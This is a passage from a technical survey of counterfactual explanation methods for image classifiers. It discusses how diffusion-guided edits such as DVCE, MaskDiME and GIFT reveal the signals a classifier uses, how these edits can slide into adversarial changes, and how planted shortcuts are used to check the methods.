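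3. Run the classifier on this estimate, and calculate which change would raise the target probability while keeping the picture close to the original.
4. Denoise by one level, with a shift in that direction, and return to step 2 until no noise remains.

The update in step 4 is

xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ) + Σ(xₜ) · ∇[c · log p(y′ | x̂ₜ) − d · D(x̂ₜ, x)] + noise

Here μ(xₜ) is the diffusion model's average prediction for the next, slightly cleaner picture, and Σ(xₜ) is the variance around it. The term p is the classifier's probability for the target class y′, D is the distance from the original, and c and d are weights. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the bracketed quantity rises fastest. If c and d were 0, the model would denoise without influence from the classifier.

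Step 2 is needed because most classifiers have trained only on clean pictures. Suppose ᾱₜ is 0.64, a pixel has the value 0.5 and its noise is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the model estimates the noise as 0.9, the clean estimate is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575, close to the original 0.5. When Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) left this step out in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, the share of edits that reached the target class fell from 95% to 37% for ConvNeXt and from 90% to 35% for Swin, both accurate ImageNet classifiers.

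DiME gets a better estimate by fully denoising the picture at every step, which takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps per edit. DVCE makes its estimate in a single step, as in the example. It also rescales the classifier gradient and the distance gradient to the same length before weighting them, so the same c and d work for different pictures and classifiers.

### Meaningful edits and adversarial changes

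Following a classifier's gradient can produce adversarial changes as well as meaningful edits. Suppose a classifier's logit is a weighted sum of the 196,608 values in a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Shifting every value by a thousandth of the brightness range, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the logit by about 2. Nobody would notice the change. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a change meets both mathematical requirements for a counterfactual image, because it reaches the target and stays close to the original.

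A diffusion model makes such changes less likely but does not prevent them. When Augustin and colleagues steered DVCE with Swin alone, a picture of a ladybird reached a probability of 0.99 for "weevil" with hardly any visible change.

To fix this, they added a second classifier that is adversarially robust, meaning it was trained with adversarial changes so that they would no longer alter its answers. The gradients of robust classifiers are less noisy and tend to point towards visible properties of the target class. Explaining only robust classifiers would avoid the problem, but they are less accurate. The robust network in the study by Väth's team was 57.9% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 87.8% for ConvNeXt.

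DVCE combines the two gradients by *cone projection*. It uses the robust helper's gradient if that lies within 30° of the gradient of the classifier under study. Otherwise, it turns the helper's gradient until the angle is 30°. A small step in the resulting direction raises the target score of the classifier under study at no less than 87% (cos 30°) of the fastest possible rate.

Cone projection still lets the helper add signals of its own. In the earlier example, the classifier under study has the score 2a, so its gradient points along a. If the helper uses only b, its gradient points along b, and cone projection gives the direction (0.87, 0.5). The edit then raises b by more than half as much as a, so a viewer would report both signals, although the classifier under study does not use b.

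Robust and ordinary classifiers use different signals. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2024) generated pictures that a robust transformer assigned to a class with high probability and an ordinary one did not. The objects kept their shapes but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. For one picture of a cabbage, the robust transformer gave the correct class a probability of 0.82 and the ordinary one gave it 0.00. A robust classifier used to help generate counterfactual images may therefore favour changes of shape even when the classifier under study depends more on texture.

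### Edits for an untrained network

To measure the helper's influence, Väth's team edited 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes towards a similar class, such as cheetah to leopard. They repeated this for six trained classifiers and one untrained network with random weights. They then checked whether other trained classifiers also assigned the edited pictures to the target class, and considered an edit adversarial if those classifiers did not.

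The table shows the results with and without the robust helper. Each range covers the different classifiers that acted as judges.

| Classifier under study | Reached target, with helper | Judges agreed, with helper | Reached target, no helper | Judges agreed, no helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| UNet | 99% | 36–57% | 95% | 5–30% |
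| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 57% | 1–3% |
| Untrained network | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

(The robust ResNet-50 is itself the helper, so removing the helper makes no difference in the first row.)

Judges assigned 14% to 23% of the untrained network's edits to the target class when the helper was used, but almost none of these edits succeeded without it. An untrained network has learned nothing about leopards, so the visible signs of the target class must have come from the helper and the diffusion model, mainly the helper.

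For the trained classifiers, agreement between judges therefore has two possible explanations. The helper may have reduced the noise in the classifier's gradient and brought out signals that the classifier uses, or it may have added signals that only the helper and the judges use. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding edits that don't reach the target according to the classifier under study. This would remove all the untrained network's edits, but it would keep an edit in which the helper has drawn the leopard's spots and the classifier responds to a faint pattern instead.

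The networks used as judges are also an imperfect substitute for people. They were trained on the same photographs as the classifiers under study, so they may rely on the same shortcuts. If several networks recognise freight cars by graffiti, they will all classify an image with added graffiti as a freight car.

### Faster and more local edits

Later methods are mostly designed to run faster than DiME and to change less of the image. When the target is a smile, DiME can also change the hair and background, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the classifier's output.

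*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) limits each update to a mask of the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest. For smiles, the mask covers the top 5% of pixels, plus a small margin. The method recalculates the mask at every step, because the important region can move as the mouth changes, and restores the original image outside it. It also replaces DiME's full denoising with a one-step estimate, which makes it more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

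The mask was essential to this shortcut. With a one-step estimate and no mask, only 55.2% of smile edits reached the target. Multiplying the gradients by eight raised this to 100%, but produced visible artefacts. Adding the mask kept the rate at 100% and lowered the FID from 15.94 to 0.71. (FID measures how much the embeddings of edited pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.)

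*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a trade-off between early and late steps. An edit at a high noise level can change a lot but tends to spread across the picture, while one at a low level stays local but may be too weak. FiRe therefore keeps the noise level fixed and updates the same noisy picture up to 15 times. After each update, a separate network predicts the clean picture in one step, and the method stops once the target probability reaches 0.85.

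In a comparison without masks, fixing the noise level raised the share of smile edits that reached the target from 90.3% to 95.2% and lowered the FID from 31.49 to 19.13. Early stopping also matters for interpretation, because without it the complete method reached the target just as often but changed more facial attributes, 1.42 on average instead of 1.22. FiRe is about three times as fast as MaskDiME, not counting the time to train its clean-picture network for each dataset.

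*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works on compressed codes instead of pixels. Its generator uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns a velocity for moving from noise to a picture. The classifier's push may oppose this velocity, so CLEAR splits the push into parts parallel and perpendicular to the velocity. If the parallel part points backwards, CLEAR weakens it in proportion to the conflict, removing 60% of it when the cosine between push and velocity is −0.3 and all of it at −0.5 or below.

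On average, CLEAR kept 83% to 89% of the opposing part. Keeping all of it raised the FID for smiles from 2.18 to 4.47, while always removing it lowered the share of edits that reached the target from 99.6% to 95.6%.

These are the results for adding or removing a smile on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs:

| Method | FID | Reached target | Average number of attributes changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
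| DiME | 18.1 | 97.0% | 2.63 |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 99.4% | 1.41 |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 99.6% | 1.30 |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 99.9% | 1.22 |

The gains were larger on ImageNet, where the classes differ more. None of DiME's edits between sorrel horses and zebras reached the target class, compared with 57.8% for DVCE, 99.7% for MaskDiME and 99.9% for CLEAR.

None of these figures shows that the classifier uses a given visible change in an edited picture. Reaching the target shows only that something in the edit changed the classifier's output. A low FID is easier to achieve when most of the picture stays the same, as Augustin's team noted for DVCE, and masks guarantee that it does. CLEAR copies everything outside its final mask from the original, so the background there has no error. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the mask is in the right place. The underlying problem, as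 Guo and colleagues note, is that these datasets contain no correct counterfactuals for comparison.

The improvements can also hide signals. A mask that covers 5% of a face can't show that the classifier responds to lighting across the whole photograph, as some skin-cancer classifiers did. CLEAR weakens the classifier's influence where it opposes the generator. The two might disagree about an unusual signal, so CLEAR could suppress it.

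### When an edit looks wrong

In discussing their own results, Väth's team argue that an edit may look wrong to people and still accurately show what the classifier responds to. If a classifier changes its answer to "leopard" for a picture that no other classifier labels a leopard, the edit may have exposed a fault in that classifier.

The argument is right that if an edit changes the classifier's answer, the classifier responds to something in that edit, however odd the picture looks. But an invisible pattern is not a candidate visual signal, and if it never occurs in ordinary photographs, as may be the case, it explains none of the classifier's usual answers. The search may also have stopped at an adversarial change when a visible signal would have worked too.

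One way to decide is to look for the same property in real photographs. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein did this for a classifier based on CLIP, which compares an image with the text of each class name. They searched for generated pictures that this classifier assigned to a class with high probability but ConvNeXt did not. For "waffle iron" the search produced waffles, for "wooden spoon" a spoon on a wooden table, and for "space bar" the words "space bar" in front of a starry background.

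These edits fail the judges' standard because they don't show the target class, but they do reveal how the CLIP classifier behaves on real images. When the team retrieved real photographs of waffles and of spoons on wooden tables, the classifier made the same mistakes. For one real waffle, it gave "waffle iron" a probability of 1.00, compared with 0.18 for ConvNeXt.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pursue the opposite goal in part of *LeapFactual*. They worry that an edit may cross the classifier's boundary between two classes without crossing the true one, so that the classifier labels a digit as a 6 even though it doesn't look like one. Their method also uses flow matching, with a flow model trained on the labels the classifier assigns. Each edit first moves the picture's code backwards along the flow for its current class, which removes properties of that class, then forwards along the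 flow for the target class, which adds new ones. The method repeats this in small steps until the classifier's label changes, and can then move further into the target class to produce what the paper calls a reliable counterfactual.

LeapFactual needs only the classifier's answers, not its gradients, so a person could take the classifier's place. To simulate this, Cao's team used CLIP to judge whether faces were smiling. The share of 1,024 edits that reached the target rose from 70.6% after five steps to 99.3% after 20. With more steps, the edited faces also moved further from the originals.

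A test on photographs of galaxies shows how the two kinds of edit differ. Cao's team trained a classifier on a fifth of the data, edited its training images towards other classes, and trained on the edits with the target classes as labels. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 79.7% with ordinary counterfactuals but rose to 82.4% with reliable ones. The ordinary edits were worse training data because they stopped where the weak classifier's prediction changed. However, that stopping point is more relevant for finding out what the classifier uses, because going further adds real properties of the target class that the classifier may not need.

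Working without a gradient also has a drawback. The flow learns what pictures with a given answer look like, so its edits can include properties that accompany the answer without influencing it, as CycleGAN's did with X-rays.

### Whose classifier the edit explains

Some methods guide the edit with their own classifier rather than an independent one that somebody wants to examine. In C-VCE, from Oueslati's team, the classifier is a layer inside the generator. It predicts attributes such as "smiling" from the noisy picture, and the rest of the network uses those predictions to remove the noise. To make an edit, the user overwrites a prediction, for example by changing "smiling" from 0 to 1. According to an external classifier, the edit worked for 97.9% of smiles, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE that works on compressed codes.

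The team also tried to add beards to women, who very rarely have them in the training photographs. The external classifier detected the change in 74.8% of the DVCE pictures but only 1.3% of the C-VCE pictures, because C-VCE mostly left the face unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues explain that C-VCE follows the correlations in its training data, and they consider this an advantage because the DVCE beards looked pasted on.

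This is a drawback when testing what a classifier uses. Suppose we want to know whether a classifier recognises men by their beards or by other features of the face. Beards and those features nearly always occur together, so only an unusual picture, such as a woman with a beard, can separate them. We can't run this test with a generator that doesn't produce such pictures, although its other edits may look more natural.

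MoPaDi, a 2026 method for microscope images of tissue, trains its classifier on the generator's features. This makes editing convenient, because changing those features directly changes the classifier's input. But the edits then explain only this new classifier. A classifier that a hospital already uses works from pixels, and may depend on a stain or scanner artefact that the features barely represent. To learn about that classifier, researchers would have to run it on the edited images and record its scores.

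DiG-IN can examine any existing classifier whose gradients are available, without a robust helper model. It adjusts the inputs to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, instead of shifting each denoising step. These inputs are the starting noise and the numbers that represent the text. The sampler adds no further randomness, so the inputs fully determine the image, and the method can trace the classifier's gradient back through the whole generation process to improve them repeatedly.

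DiG-IN starts its search by captioning the original picture and replacing the class name, so that "a dog at the beach" becomes "a cat at the beach". Stable Diffusion therefore adds features it associates with cats before the classifier has any influence, and the classifier may use only some of them. A useful control would be to start from the same edited caption, leave out the classifier's gradient, and see which changes still appear.

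DiG-IN also penalises changes to the background, and this penalty would hide a classifier's dependence on the background. In a different experiment, DiG-IN penalised changes to the object instead, and searched for background edits that raised or lowered the activation of a neuron that earlier researchers had linked to the background of fiddler crab pictures. Lowering the activation removed the sand. The probability of "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04 in one picture, although the crab hardly changed, and from 0.86 to 0.16 in another. In a picture of a prairie chicken, removing the dry grass lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.87 to 0.01.

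These findings are local, and small changes to the animals may also have affected the scores. Still, they are better evidence of what the classifier uses than a convincing image of a new animal, because each edit mainly changes one named thing and the score changes a lot.

### Realism and faithfulness

Most user studies of these methods measure how good the edited pictures look. When Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein compared DiG-IN with DVCE, participants preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of cases and DVCE in 18.1%. They rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's pictures as realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's. Part of this advantage probably comes from DiG-IN's use of Stable Diffusion, a stronger generator, rather than from a better account of the classifier.

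A counterfactual image can also look realistic without showing a meaningful change. In the original DVCE study, 20 people rated pictures from DVCE and from an adapted version of Blended Diffusion, an editing method. They found Blended Diffusion's pictures more realistic (52.2% against 34.7%) but saw meaningful changes in them less often (38.7% against 62.0%). Raters could judge a picture realistic even if it didn't show the target class at all.

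Realism has also been tested in medicine. In 2025, Ilanchezian and colleagues used a diffusion model guided by a classifier to add or remove signs of disease in retinal images, then asked ophthalmologists to tell the edited images from real ones. The ophthalmologists could not distinguish the edited photographs, but recognised edited cross-sectional scans more often than chance. The result matters for teaching because students should see believable examples of a disease.

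An edit can convince an ophthalmologist without showing which signs the classifier uses. Suppose a disease causes both bleeding and pale deposits, but the classifier responds only to the bleeding. An edit that adds both would look convincing because the two often occur together. An edit that adds only the bleeding might look less typical, but it would show more accurately what the classifier responds to.

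## Faces, toy scenes and driving: grouping and describing many edits

Removing the dry grass from a picture of a prairie chicken shows what a classifier uses in that one picture. To find out what it uses for a whole class, someone has to work out what many edits have in common, as the two dermatologists did with 960 pairs of skin images. Several recent methods automate part of this work by clustering the edits, using language models to describe and summarise them, or counting how often the same kind of edit changes the classifier's answer.

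### Clustering edits by direction

Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, introduced CDLC, which clusters edits instead of images. They tested it on a network that sorts dermoscopic images into eight kinds of skin lesion, using a collection of 29,468 images. CDLC treats each target class separately:

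1. Take the training images that the classifier assigns to other classes, and use a classifier-guided diffusion model to edit each one towards the target class.
2. Encode the original and the edited image. The encoder comes from Stable Diffusion and turns each image into a code of 4,096 numbers, z for the original and z′ for the edit.
3. Subtract the codes and scale the difference to length 1: d = (z′ − z) / ‖z′ − z‖.
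4. Group the differences with spherical k-means, which assigns each one to the centre at the smallest angle. Each centre is the average of its group, scaled back to length 1.
5. To see what a centre c stands for, add it to the code of a new image, decode z + αc into a picture, and record the classifier's output. The number α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose the codes had only two numbers, one for the darkness of the lesion and one for the redness of the skin, and four edits changed them by (1, 0), (4.8, 1.4), (0, 1) and (1.4, 4.8). The first two edits mainly darken the lesion, and the last two mainly redden the skin. Ordinary k-means with two groups would put the two small edits in one group and the two large ones in the other. Scaling each change to length 1 gives (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28), (0, 1) and (0.28, 0.96). The cosine similarity is now 0.96 within each pair and at most 0.54 across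 pairs, so the edits are grouped by what they change. The two centres are (0.99, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.99).

Suppose the diffusion model also tints every edited image violet, which adds 3 to a third number in the code. The two small edits become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), with a cosine of 0.90, while the cosine between (1, 0, 3) and the large edit (4.8, 1.4, 3) is only 0.75. Spherical k-means again groups the small edits together and the large ones together, and both centres contain the tint, even though the classifier may not respond to violet.

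### Two lists for skin lesions

CDLC succeeds CDCT, which *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2024) had applied to the same images. CDCT keeps every intermediate picture between an original and its counterfactual, 1,861,704 images in all, and trains a variational autoencoder on them. It then varies one number in the autoencoder's code at a time, between −3 and 3, to find the changes that most raise the probability of the target class.

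A search like this can miss a property that involves several numbers at once, whereas a CDLC centre can change all 4,096. CDLC also needs no autoencoder training. For melanoma, it found its directions in about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, while CDCT's search took about 80 minutes on a graphics processor. But generating the counterfactual images took more than 40 hours with either method, so CDLC saves little of the total time.

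The table compares some of their findings. The percentages are success rates, meaning the share of test images in which the edit raised the probability of the target class.

| Target class | CDCT | CDLC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma | Darker lesion and skin (84%), dark image corners (73%) | Purplish centre (71%) |
| Mole | Redder image (84%) | No reliable direction |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Whiter image (80%) | Reddish centre with blue-grey dots (84%) |
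| Dermatofibroma, a harmless growth | White patch in the centre (65%) | Pinkish veil with uneven pigment (85%) |

Other evidence supports some of the signals CDCT found. Dark corners are a known artefact of this image collection, and doctors recognise a white, scar-like patch as a sign of dermatofibroma. The team also measured the colours of the original images and found that the skin around moles was redder on average than in any other class. The edits suggest that the classifier responds to this redness.

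The two methods' lists have little in common, even though both methods used the same kind of network, the same images and the same way of making counterfactuals. For basal cell carcinoma, one method's edit whitens the image and the other's reddens the lesion. The classifier could respond to both edits, but the difference may also come from how each encoder represents an image.

Varshney and colleagues report that CDLC's directions often add pink or violet, whatever the target class. They suggest that the diffusion model may cause this, though the classifier could also have learned colour correlations, or the colours could be real signs of disease. The eight melanoma directions were also similar to each other. Their average cosine was 0.68, an angle of about 47°, while unrelated directions in such a large space would be close to 90° apart. A tint shared by all the edits would make the directions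 similar in this way. Researchers could test for this by repeating the procedure with a classifier trained on shuffled labels, then subtracting any directions that still appear.

The success rates are hard to interpret without such a control because they count even tiny increases in probability, so a meaningless edit might succeed in about half of the images. The rates also depend on α, which the team chose separately for each direction to balance success and realism. For squamous cell carcinoma, raising α from 60 to 80 increased the success rate from 52% to 70% but made the pictures less realistic. By a stricter measure, at least one direction raised the probability by about 5 percentage points or more in 78% of test images for melanoma and 41% for squamous cell carcinoma.

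### Describing edits in words

A person still has to look at CDLC's edited images and name what changed. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, automated this step too, and added a test of each name. GIFT has four stages:

1. Make counterfactual images for many originals.
2. Have a vision-language model describe how the two images in each pair differ.
3. Give all the descriptions to a language model, along with the direction in which each edit changed the classifier's answer, and ask for the factors that recur. The prompt calls the classes only 0 and 1, so the model can't guess the factors from their names.
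4. Test each proposed factor on other images.

The last stage begins with a cheap filter. Another model answers whether the property c is present in each image, and the software compares these answers with the classifier's output y, using a measure called directed information:

DI = I(c; y) / H(c)

H(c) is the uncertainty about whether an image has the property, and I(c; y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know the classifier's answer. DI is 0 if the property and the answer are unrelated, and 100% if we can always tell from the answer whether the property is there. For faces and driving scenes, the team kept properties with a DI of at least 15%. DI measures only correlation, so in the earlier example with signals a and b, b has a DI of 53% even though the classifier doesn't use it.

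An image editor then adds the property to images without it and removes it from images that have it. Suppose it does this to 200 faces to test whether glasses make a classifier label a face "old". In 32 faces the label changes as predicted, to "old" when glasses are added or to "young" when they are removed. In 9 faces it changes the other way. The share that changed as predicted, 32/200 or 16%, estimates the probability that glasses are a necessary and sufficient cause of the label (PNS). Subtracting the 9 opposite changes gives the causal concept effect, 23/200 or 11.5%.

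### Toy scenes with known rules

CLEVR is a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects of different shapes, colours and materials. Zablocki's team trained 12 classifiers on it, a convolutional network and a transformer for each of six rules, such as "the scene contains a purple object". They counted GIFT as successful on a classifier if the true rule ranked first after the last stage. GIFT succeeded on 11 of the 12, but on only 4 when the team described each image separately instead of describing the difference within a pair.

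| Rule | PNS, convolutional network | PNS, transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purple object | 71% | 70% |
| Yellow rubber object | 68% | 72% |
| Cyan object | 62% | 63% |
| Red metal object | Not found | 71% |
| Rubber object | 30% | 31% |
| Metal object | 24% | 37% |

In the failed trial, the language model proposed "red object" (PNS 44%) and "metal object" (PNS 14%) but never the combination. When the researchers combined the two by hand, PNS rose to 62%.

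The last stage can also greatly underestimate a signal, as these figures show. If a classifier had learned its rule perfectly, exact edits would give a PNS of 100%, but the true rules reached only 24% to 72%. The values for metal and rubber are probably low because a scene often contains several such objects, so the rule still holds after one is removed. Failed edits and wrong answers about which objects are present would lower the values further. A low PNS is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores a property.

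CLEVR is also an easy case because the models that described and edited the scenes were specially suited to it, and each classifier had a single rule that can be stated in a few words.

### What makes a face look old to a classifier

For photographs of celebrities, the team switched to general-purpose models and studied a network that labels faces "old" or "young". The six properties that passed the filter were:

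| Property | DI | PNS | Causal concept effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Forehead wrinkles | 26.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 20.7% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Drooping eyelids | 15.4% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

A receding hairline correlated most strongly with the classifier's answer but had one of the smallest effects, while glasses had the largest effect despite a low correlation. StylEx also found glasses to be the top attribute for perceived age, although with a different classifier. Zablocki's team suspects that the training photographs are biased, with glasses and the label "old" often appearing together.

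The team then edited several properties at once. Glasses with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes reached the highest PNS, 28.9%. The team interprets the combinations as a better understanding of the classifier, but this one adds little, since the separate values of its parts sum to 30%. Glasses with a receding hairline scored somewhat higher than the sum of their separate values (25.4% against 21%), and a receding hairline with forehead wrinkles scored lower (8.2% against 12%). Even the best combination left most answers unchanged, perhaps because the classifier uses many other properties or because the edits were too weak.

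### Cars in the left lane

The third test used BDD-OIA, a collection of photographs from the front cameras of cars in city traffic. Zemni and colleagues had deliberately trained a classifier to use a shortcut. It was supposed to judge whether the car can turn right, but training images were also labelled "cannot turn right" whenever vehicles were on the left.

GIFT produced three strong explanations for "cannot turn right":

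- dense traffic, with a PNS of 53%
- dense traffic in the left lane, with 47%
- dense traffic close to the car, with 29%

The second is the planted shortcut, which never appeared among the hypotheses that language models generated without counterfactual images. People who saw only photographs and the classifier's answers never suggested it either, but 65% of the people to whom Zemni's team showed counterfactual images noticed it. GIFT's descriptions make the shortcut harder to overlook, though one successful run on one classifier can't be compared directly with the percentage of people who noticed it.

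Zablocki and colleagues consider dense traffic in general a reasonable basis for the classifier's answer. But an edit that adds dense traffic probably also adds cars on the left, which alone might account for most of its effect. Adding cars only on the right while keeping the left lane empty would separate the two explanations. Without that test, a reader who looked only at the top of the list might conclude that the classifier was behaving sensibly.

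### Errors that the last stage catches

Both CDLC and the first three stages of GIFT can pick up artifacts of the generator. If a diffusion model tints every edit violet, the descriptions will mention violet and the language model may list it as a factor. GIFT's last stage usually catches this error by applying the change to other images with a different editor. If violet doesn't affect the classifier, its outputs should stay the same. The check is weaker when both editors are diffusion models that produce similar artifacts.

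A description can also name the wrong property of a real change. If a counterfactual turns a red metal ball brown, the classifier might be relying on the presence of red objects, the presence of red metal objects or the absence of brown ones. The last stage can identify the right explanation by ranking the candidates, as it did for most of the toy scenes, but only if the right one is among them. It does not reliably reject a description that is too broad. If the classifier relies only on traffic in the left lane, editing "dense traffic" can still change its output, because the edit also changes the left lane.

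The last stage is least able to catch off-target changes. If an editor adds wrinkles to a forehead and also greys the hair, any change in the classifier's answer counts as an effect of the wrinkles. Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the editor leaves other properties "relatively undisturbed". Placebo edits such as adding a scarf could miss this error, so someone would have to measure the hair before and after the edit.

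The filter can wrongly reject a signal that the classifier uses. For example, a suppressor signal, which helps the classifier cancel out something else, may be nearly uncorrelated with the classifier's answers. It would then have a low DI, so the editor would never test it.

### Counting which segments matter

Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, obtained names for the edits more directly. A segmentation model divides each image into labelled parts, such as "rock" or "tree". The software edits one part at a time by blurring it, shifting its colour or filling it with something else, and notes whether the classifier's answer changes. For a label l, the count is

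CoF(l) = number of segments labelled l whose edit changes the answer

These counts do not depend on where a signal appears, but SpRAy's heatmap clusters do. Hinns and Martens confirmed this weakness by placing digits in four different positions. SpRAy's clusters followed the digits' position more than their shape.

The first test used an obvious signal, a different background colour for each class of handwritten digit. Recolouring the background changed the trained network's answer every time. In a more realistic case, a network learned to recognise climbing from photographs that all showed natural rock. Of the image segments that changed the answer from "climbing" when blurred, 46.2% were rock and 11.7% were trees, the second most common type. The network was 99.4% accurate on its training images but only 21.4% accurate on test images with different surroundings, such as indoor climbing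 walls.

They also used a diffusion model to replace the water with grass in ImageNet pictures of rowing boats. This changed a standard network's prediction for 68.8% of segments labelled "river" and 71.5% of those labelled "sea". The water clearly seems to matter, but the percentages also include the effects of unintended changes. In one picture, the diffusion model altered the faces of the people in the boat and wrote text across the grass. Replacing the water with newly generated water would be a good placebo edit.

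A shortcut can look unimportant when its effect is measured over all images rather than only those that contain it. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures used to train a network to tell horses from zebras. Removing a watermark changed the network's answer in 1.2% of all images, compared with 5.3% for blurring a tree and 4.6% for blurring grass. Among images in which the software had detected a watermark, the figure was 24.5%, the highest of any label. But banners were close at 23.8%, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the software filled in watermarks but blurred other segments. Someone who didn't already know about the watermarks would have reason to investigate several labels.

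### Using other classifiers to describe an edit

Other classifiers can also identify what an edit changed. In counterfactual alignment, which Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) proposed in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, an autoencoder turns an image into a code z₀ and back. The software moves the code in the direction that lowers the score of the base classifier f:

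z = z₀ − λ · ∂f/∂z

It increases λ until the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, has dropped by 0.6 or begins to rise. It then runs a second classifier g on the same images and divides the two changes:

relative change = [g(edited) − g(original)] / [f(edited) − f(original)]

If a smile score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and an eyebrow score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.5. Values near 0 mean the edit hardly affects the second classifier, and negative values mean the two scores move in opposite directions.

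Cohen's team compared classifiers for 40 facial properties, averaging over 400 images per class. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the training labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but edits for one had little effect on the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the labels, yet edits for one produced a high relative change in the prediction for the other. The team concludes that the classifier introduced this second relationship. The autoencoder is another possible source, since it may change the mouth whenever it changes the nose. Editing only the smile and checking the pointy-nose score would distinguish between the two explanations.

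The method was validated on a deliberately biased classifier, built by adding 0.3 times the arched-eyebrow score to the smile score. In one example, the relative change of the eyebrow classifier rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This rise reveals the bias but does not measure its size. With a weight of 0.3, the eyebrows contributed 0.3 × 0.97, or about 29%, of the change in the combined score.

The method can also compare classifiers. Waterbirds is a dataset in which the type of bird is correlated with a background of land or water. The table shows the relative change in a separate water classifier, and the AUROC on pictures where the background points to the wrong type of bird.

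| Training method | Relative change in water score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO, which minimises error across known groups | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice, which repeats misclassified examples | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The classifiers that depended less on water did better, as expected, although three models are too few to show how closely the two measures agree. Cohen and colleagues also point out that the second classifier may not detect what its name suggests. If a cow classifier and a chicken classifier both respond to beaches, an edit that adds a beach will change both scores even if it leaves the animals unchanged.

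### Editing the embedding for a subjective label

Some labels are matters of opinion, such as whether a photograph is too private to share. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, studied this case with a method called DeX, which produces no edited image. A vision-language model describes the photograph, and a language model reduces the description to tags such as "woman" and "romantic moment". DeX then forms every combination of up to three tags and removes each one from the photograph's embedding x:

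x̂ = x − e

Like CLIP, the network gives texts and images comparable embeddings. The direction e is the difference between the embeddings of two texts, scaled to length 1. One text names the tags, and the other is neutral, such as "a photo of object". If the classifier's output changes from "private" to "public", the tags count as an explanation.

DeX found at least one explanation for 99.4% of the correctly classified private photographs in one dataset, PrivacyAlert, and 92% in another, VISPR. It has many chances to succeed, since seven tags already give 63 combinations. Baia and Cavallaro therefore also tried 200 random changes per photograph, which altered the classifier's answer for 22% of photographs in PrivacyAlert and 46% in VISPR. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.7 in the new answer reduced these figures to 3% and 26%. Subtracting tags taken from unrelated photographs would be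 a closer comparison than random changes, because those changes also have a meaning.

The classifier in these tests was linear, with logit w · x + b, so subtracting e lowers the logit by w · e, whatever the photograph contains. If removing "woman" lowers the logit for "private" by 2, it will reverse the answer for every photograph classified as private with a logit below 2, and for none with a higher one. Each combination of tags therefore has the same effect on the logit in every photograph, and the explanations differ only because the tags and starting scores differ. They can't capture a woman mattering more in a bedroom than in an office.

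Baia and Cavallaro also clustered the explanations by topic. Most of those for PrivacyAlert were about nudity and intimate moments, while those for VISPR ranged from documents and smartphones to cars with visible number plates. A classifier trained on PrivacyAlert may therefore have learned a much narrower concept of privacy than the dataset's name suggests.

The tags limit what such clusters can reveal. For some photographs, the description mentioned people but the language model left "people" out of the tags. Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the presence of people may be enough for a photograph to count as private in these datasets. DeX can't test that on a photograph that lacks the "people" tag.

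## Images with planted shortcuts: checking the methods against a known answer

Baia and Cavallaro could only suspect that their classifiers label a photograph private because it shows people, since nobody has a full list of the signals those classifiers use. Almost any classifier trained on ordinary photographs has the same problem. If a method proposes three signals, a researcher can test each one by editing images, but can't tell how many others the method missed. Planting a shortcut gives researchers at least one known answer. They add a signal to the training images so that it usually appears with one class, train a classifier, and check whether the method finds the signal.

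A classifier may not use a planted signal. In the coloured-bar experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the network did not use colour even when it matched the class in 90% of pictures. Researchers therefore have to edit the planted signal and see whether the classifier's score changes before they use the classifier as a test case. The classifier may also have learned shortcuts that nobody planted, so the known answer may be incomplete.

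### Waterbirds and UrbanCars

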